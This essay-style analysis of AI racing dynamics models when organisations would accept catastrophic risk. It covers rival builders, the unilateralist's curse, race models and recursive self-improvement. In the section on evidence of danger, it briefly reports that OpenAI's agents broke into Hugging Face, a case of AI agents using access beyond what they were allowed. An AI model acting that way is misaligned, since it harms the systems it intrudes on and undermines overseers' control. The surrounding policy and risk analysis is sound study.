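Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk higher living standards would justify. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the best choice is to use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefits of consumption level off faster, at a rate economists consider ordinary, the best choice is four and a half years and a 4% chance. At a 2% annual risk, the best choice in both cases is not to use the AI at all. Jones made up the annual risks for illustration, but the example shows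 that two people who agree about the danger and economic growth can differ eightfold in the risk they would accept.

### How rivals raise the threshold

The formula changes if somebody else might build the system anyway. Let *q* be the probability that a rival builds it if you don't. Suppose that the rival's system would be exactly as dangerous as yours, that a second system would add no further risk, and that you would gain nothing from the rival's success. Refusing to build then prevents the catastrophe only if the rival also refuses, and the threshold becomes

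*p* < *G* / (*G* + (1 − *q*)*L*)

For someone who thinks a catastrophe 99 times as bad as success would be good, the results are:

| Chance that a rival builds if you don't | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 100% | any risk short of certainty |

At 100%, refusing does nothing to reduce the danger and only gives up the benefits.

This means that one optimist can raise the number of willing builders by far more than one. Suppose ten organisations face the gains and losses in the table, and one puts the risk at 0.5% while the other nine put it at 8%. If they all expect the others to hold back, only the optimist builds. If the nine become 90% sure that the optimist will build, their thresholds rise to 9% and all ten are willing to build, although nobody's estimate of the risk has changed.

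Beliefs about rivals can also be wrong. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

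An organisation that considers itself more careful than its rivals has a further reason to build, which Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls the "saviour premium". If its system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 20% chance, building first halves the risk. The worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger this reason is. Several organisations can believe they are the most careful at the same time, although at most one can be the safest.

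Expecting rivals to stop lowers the level of risk at which a developer would stop building. Anthropic, as quoted in Lawfare, offered to pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, which suggests that its threshold may be much lower when its rivals are not racing.

### The chance that at least one organisation is willing

For a dangerous system to get built, one willing organisation may be enough. If *N* organisations decide independently and each has a probability *w* of being willing, the chance that at least one is willing is

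1 − (1 − *w*)^*N*

| Willing share | 3 independent organisations | 10 independent | 30 independent | 10 with identical views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 80% | 99.6% | almost 100% | 42% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% | 5% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 1% |

The 42% is the share of published researchers in the 2023 survey who gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance. It is only an illustration, because using it as the share of organisations willing to build assumes that organisations resemble researchers picked at random and that every one of them has a threshold of exactly 5%. The result depends heavily on this share, as the lower rows show. With ten independent organisations, at least one is nearly certain to build if the share is 42%, but there is a nine-in-ten chance that none will if it is 1%.

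The chance that at least one organisation is willing depends just as much on whether the organisations decide independently. If all ten always reach the same conclusion, they are either all willing or all unwilling, so this chance falls to the chance for a single organisation. When the share is 42%, the average number of willing organisations is 4.2 in both cases, but independent organisations nearly always include a few willing ones.

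The truth is probably in between. If the ten are equally likely to share one view or to decide independently, the probability of at least one willing organisation is 71%, 23% or 5% for the three shares in the table. Frontier companies read the same research, hire one another's staff and learn of the same accidents, which should make their views more alike. But people who disagree with a cautious employer can leave and start a company. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) lists four start-ups working on recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), one of which, Recursive, is wholly committed to it. Such companies are not a random sample of the field, because their founders were already willing.

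### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful people who want what is best for everyone can produce a bad result if each is free to act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares this to an auction. If bidders' guesses of an object's value are right on average, the highest guess is probably too high, and the person who made it wins and overpays. Similarly, when any one of several people can take a risky action, the person who most overestimates its value decides for everybody.

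One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released one or two dozen European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but did not. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

In their model, the action has a true value that nobody knows, and each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so acting does harm, and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Even an actor who is not biased, selfish or reckless will wrongly judge the action worthwhile if their error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten independent actors makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84^10, or about 82%. With four actors, it is about 50%.

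If the true value is +1 instead, at least one of the ten will almost certainly act, which is the right result. The curse therefore does harm only when the action is a bad idea.

People who know about the curse can correct for it by asking what their estimate would imply if it were the highest in the group. Under simple assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four actors should go ahead only if their own estimate is above 1, rather than above zero. A majority vote also works well. In the example with ten actors and a true value of −1, the chance that six or more judge the action worthwhile is about 0.2%.

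A vote among AI companies would work less well. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to act only because they decided long ago that acting would be a mistake, and so never developed the ability. Leaving them out biases the vote towards going ahead. For example, a researcher who never founded a company because they thought frontier AI was too dangerous to work on would have no vote.

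Sometimes one actor can also block what everyone else wants. For example, if a pause requires every frontier developer to join, the one least in favor can prevent it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes how much this matters in practice, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice. Many advances came from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons. History is also a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to record the unilateral action that caused it.

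### How a race makes each builder less careful

The number of willing builders can affect both whether anyone builds AI and how carefully they build it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that fully understand the danger and choose how many precautions to take. Each team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

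Teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins. In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible difference in capability would, the probability of disaster in this case is as follows.

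| Number of teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

These results come from a deliberately simple model and are not forecasts, but they show that adding teams can create danger even when no team underestimates it. With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning, so it gives up less by cutting a precaution that would matter only if it won.

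More information can increase the risk. In this example, it rises from 50% to 67% when two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a small lead cuts precautions to stay ahead. Extra teams, which otherwise increase the risk, can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, since a weak and desperate team is then less likely to win.

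### Whether to start recursive self-improvement

In November 2026, the computer scientist Conitzer, who works on game theory, used it to model two players deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement. Each player gains 1 by starting. Starting also causes expected damage *r* to both players, where *r* combines how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be. If neither starts, both get zero.

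Conitzer considers two extremes. In one, each start adds its own damage, so two starts cause 2*r* in damage. In the other, the danger is shared, so two starts are no worse than one. The table extends the shared version to all three of his values of *r*.

| Expected damage *r* | Each start adds damage | The danger is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start and gain 1/2 | Both start and gain 3/4 |
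| 3/4 | Both start and lose 1/2 | Both start and gain 1/4 |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Both start and lose 1/2, or neither starts |

The middle case in the first column is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither started. When *r* is 3/2 and the damage adds up, starting hurts even the player who does it, so no agreement is needed to prevent it.

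When *r* is 3/2 and the danger is shared, each player's best choice depends on what the other does. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one neighbour's candles are enough to burn it down, so a neighbour who expects the other to light candles loses nothing by lighting some too. He thinks both could end up lighting large candles out of habit, because they had always lit small ones safely, but that they should be able to agree on the safer course.

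Agreement is harder if the players disagree about how large the danger is. Suppose one player thinks *r* is 1/4 and the other thinks it is 3/2. The optimist starts whatever the other does, and the worried player, knowing this, does better by starting too. Both hold back only if each thinks the danger is large and trusts that the other thinks so too.

### If few organisations have the computing power

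Frontier AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, as Scher and colleagues note, so *N* is small and the calculation for ten or thirty organisations may overstate the danger. With only three independent organisations and a willing share of 5%, the chance that at least one is willing is 14%.

At a willing share of 42%, however, three organisations are enough for an 80% chance that at least one is willing. The number of capable organisations is also unlikely to stay fixed. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, the next closest country would probably need a couple of years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took four months, and that the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt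 data centre would take 12 months. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability.

Scarce computing power therefore weakens the claim that someone will build a dangerous system as soon as it is possible, especially if few are willing. The claim that someone will eventually build one is harder to refute, unless governments use the scarcity to prevent it. For example, Scher and colleagues propose banning unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Such a ban could work only if frontier AI requires more computing power than people have at home.

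### If organisations decide rather than individuals

An organisation might refuse to build even if many of its staff are willing. Suppose nine people run each organisation, they decide by majority vote, and their views are independent of one another.

| Share of individuals who are willing | At least one of ten organisations builds if one leader decides | At least one builds if a majority of nine decides |
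|---|---|---|
| 42% | 99.6% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 0.03% |

Majority voting almost eliminates the danger from a small willing minority, but it makes little difference when the minority is as large as 42%.

Real companies are unlikely to get this much protection, because self-selection makes their leaders' views more alike. If all nine agree with the founder, the result is the same as if the founder decided alone. Some leaders also build despite thinking the risk is high, so a company can be willing to build even if none of its leaders thinks the risk is small.

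Governments might take the decision away from companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes an OpenAI report from June, which argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. If they did, the calculation would apply to the governments that could permit frontier development, and the share willing to do so would depend on their beliefs and thresholds. A cautious government would also have to stop willing companies in its own territory for its caution to have much effect.

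Surveys of individual researchers therefore can't show how many organisations would build. They are better evidence of whether a willing leader could find enough staff. The rest of the argument concerns leaders and governments, whose views are much less well documented.

### If the low estimates are right

If the true probability of catastrophe is one in a million, an organisation that builds because it estimated the risk at below 1% has made a sensible decision, and its more worried rivals would be holding back needlessly.

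But a decision to build is poor evidence that building is safe. In the example of the unilateralist's curse, at least one of ten actors goes ahead almost 100% of the time if the true value is +1 and 82% if it is −1. An observer who initially thought the two values equally likely should raise the probability of +1 only from 50% to 55% after seeing that someone had gone ahead.

The number who go ahead is much more informative. On average, eight of the ten would act if the true value were +1, and between one and two would if it were −1. But people who considered building frontier AI and decided against it are hard to count, since most never had a company that could announce the decision.

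Low estimates of catastrophic risk may be right, so it does not follow that builders who hold them are reckless, or that the world will probably end because such builders exist. But if frontier AI becomes very dangerous, some capable organisations may still judge it safe, and their confidence would not reduce the danger.

### If evidence of danger changes minds

Serious accidents seem to have changed some beliefs and thresholds. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt, Axios reported. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in September. According to Axios, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI still released its GPT-6 Astra model at about the same time.

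If evidence reduced each of ten independent organisations' chance of being willing to build from 42% to 5%, the chance that at least one was willing would fall from 99.6% to 40%. If each organisation's chance fell to 1%, the chance that at least one was willing would still be 10%. Public evidence, such as an accident that everyone can examine, could lower the chance further than these figures suggest, because it should also make the organisations' views more alike. But the evidence would have to come before anyone built the dangerous system, and it would have to persuade even the most optimistic organisation.

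Tan argues that even a severe warning, short of extinction, would not slow the race by itself. In his model, two players compete to deploy AGI. The winner takes a prize if the system is safe, and both suffer equally if it is not. Suppose that the prize is worth 10, building costs 1, each player loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. The first to deploy can expect 8 − 20 − 1 = −13, and the other player can expect −20, so both expect to lose but the first to deploy loses less. If each player's loss in a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the figures would be −193 and −200, and going first would still be better by 7. The gap stays the same because both players face the same expected loss from catastrophe, whoever deploys.

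This result depends on assuming that if one player holds back, the other deploys an equally dangerous system. It also applies only to warnings about how bad a catastrophe would be. A warning about how likely a catastrophe is can change the decision even in Tan's model, because the winner gets the prize only if the system is safe. In the example, however, going first remains better until the probability of catastrophe passes 90%.

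Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by letting both sides pause. Two states choose between racing towards superintelligence, with an assumed 15% chance of catastrophe, and stopping to make it safe. If both think losing control would be costly enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. At lower perceived costs, several other results are possible:

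- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other, but either would race if it expected the other to.
- The leader pauses and the state that is behind races, hoping to overtake it.

Growing concern can therefore stop a race, but both the leading state and the one behind may have to share it. Roussel and colleagues find, however, that states are more inclined to race when they are confident that superintelligence is possible, so a breakthrough that made superintelligence look dangerous could also give them more reason to race. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

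Evidence of danger reduces the number of willing builders most when it comes with a way to check that rivals have stopped, or a promise to share the benefits. In Tan's model, a player certain to receive half the prize after coming second would have no reason to go first. Without either, warnings could persuade every organisation that AI is dangerous and still leave several willing to build it.
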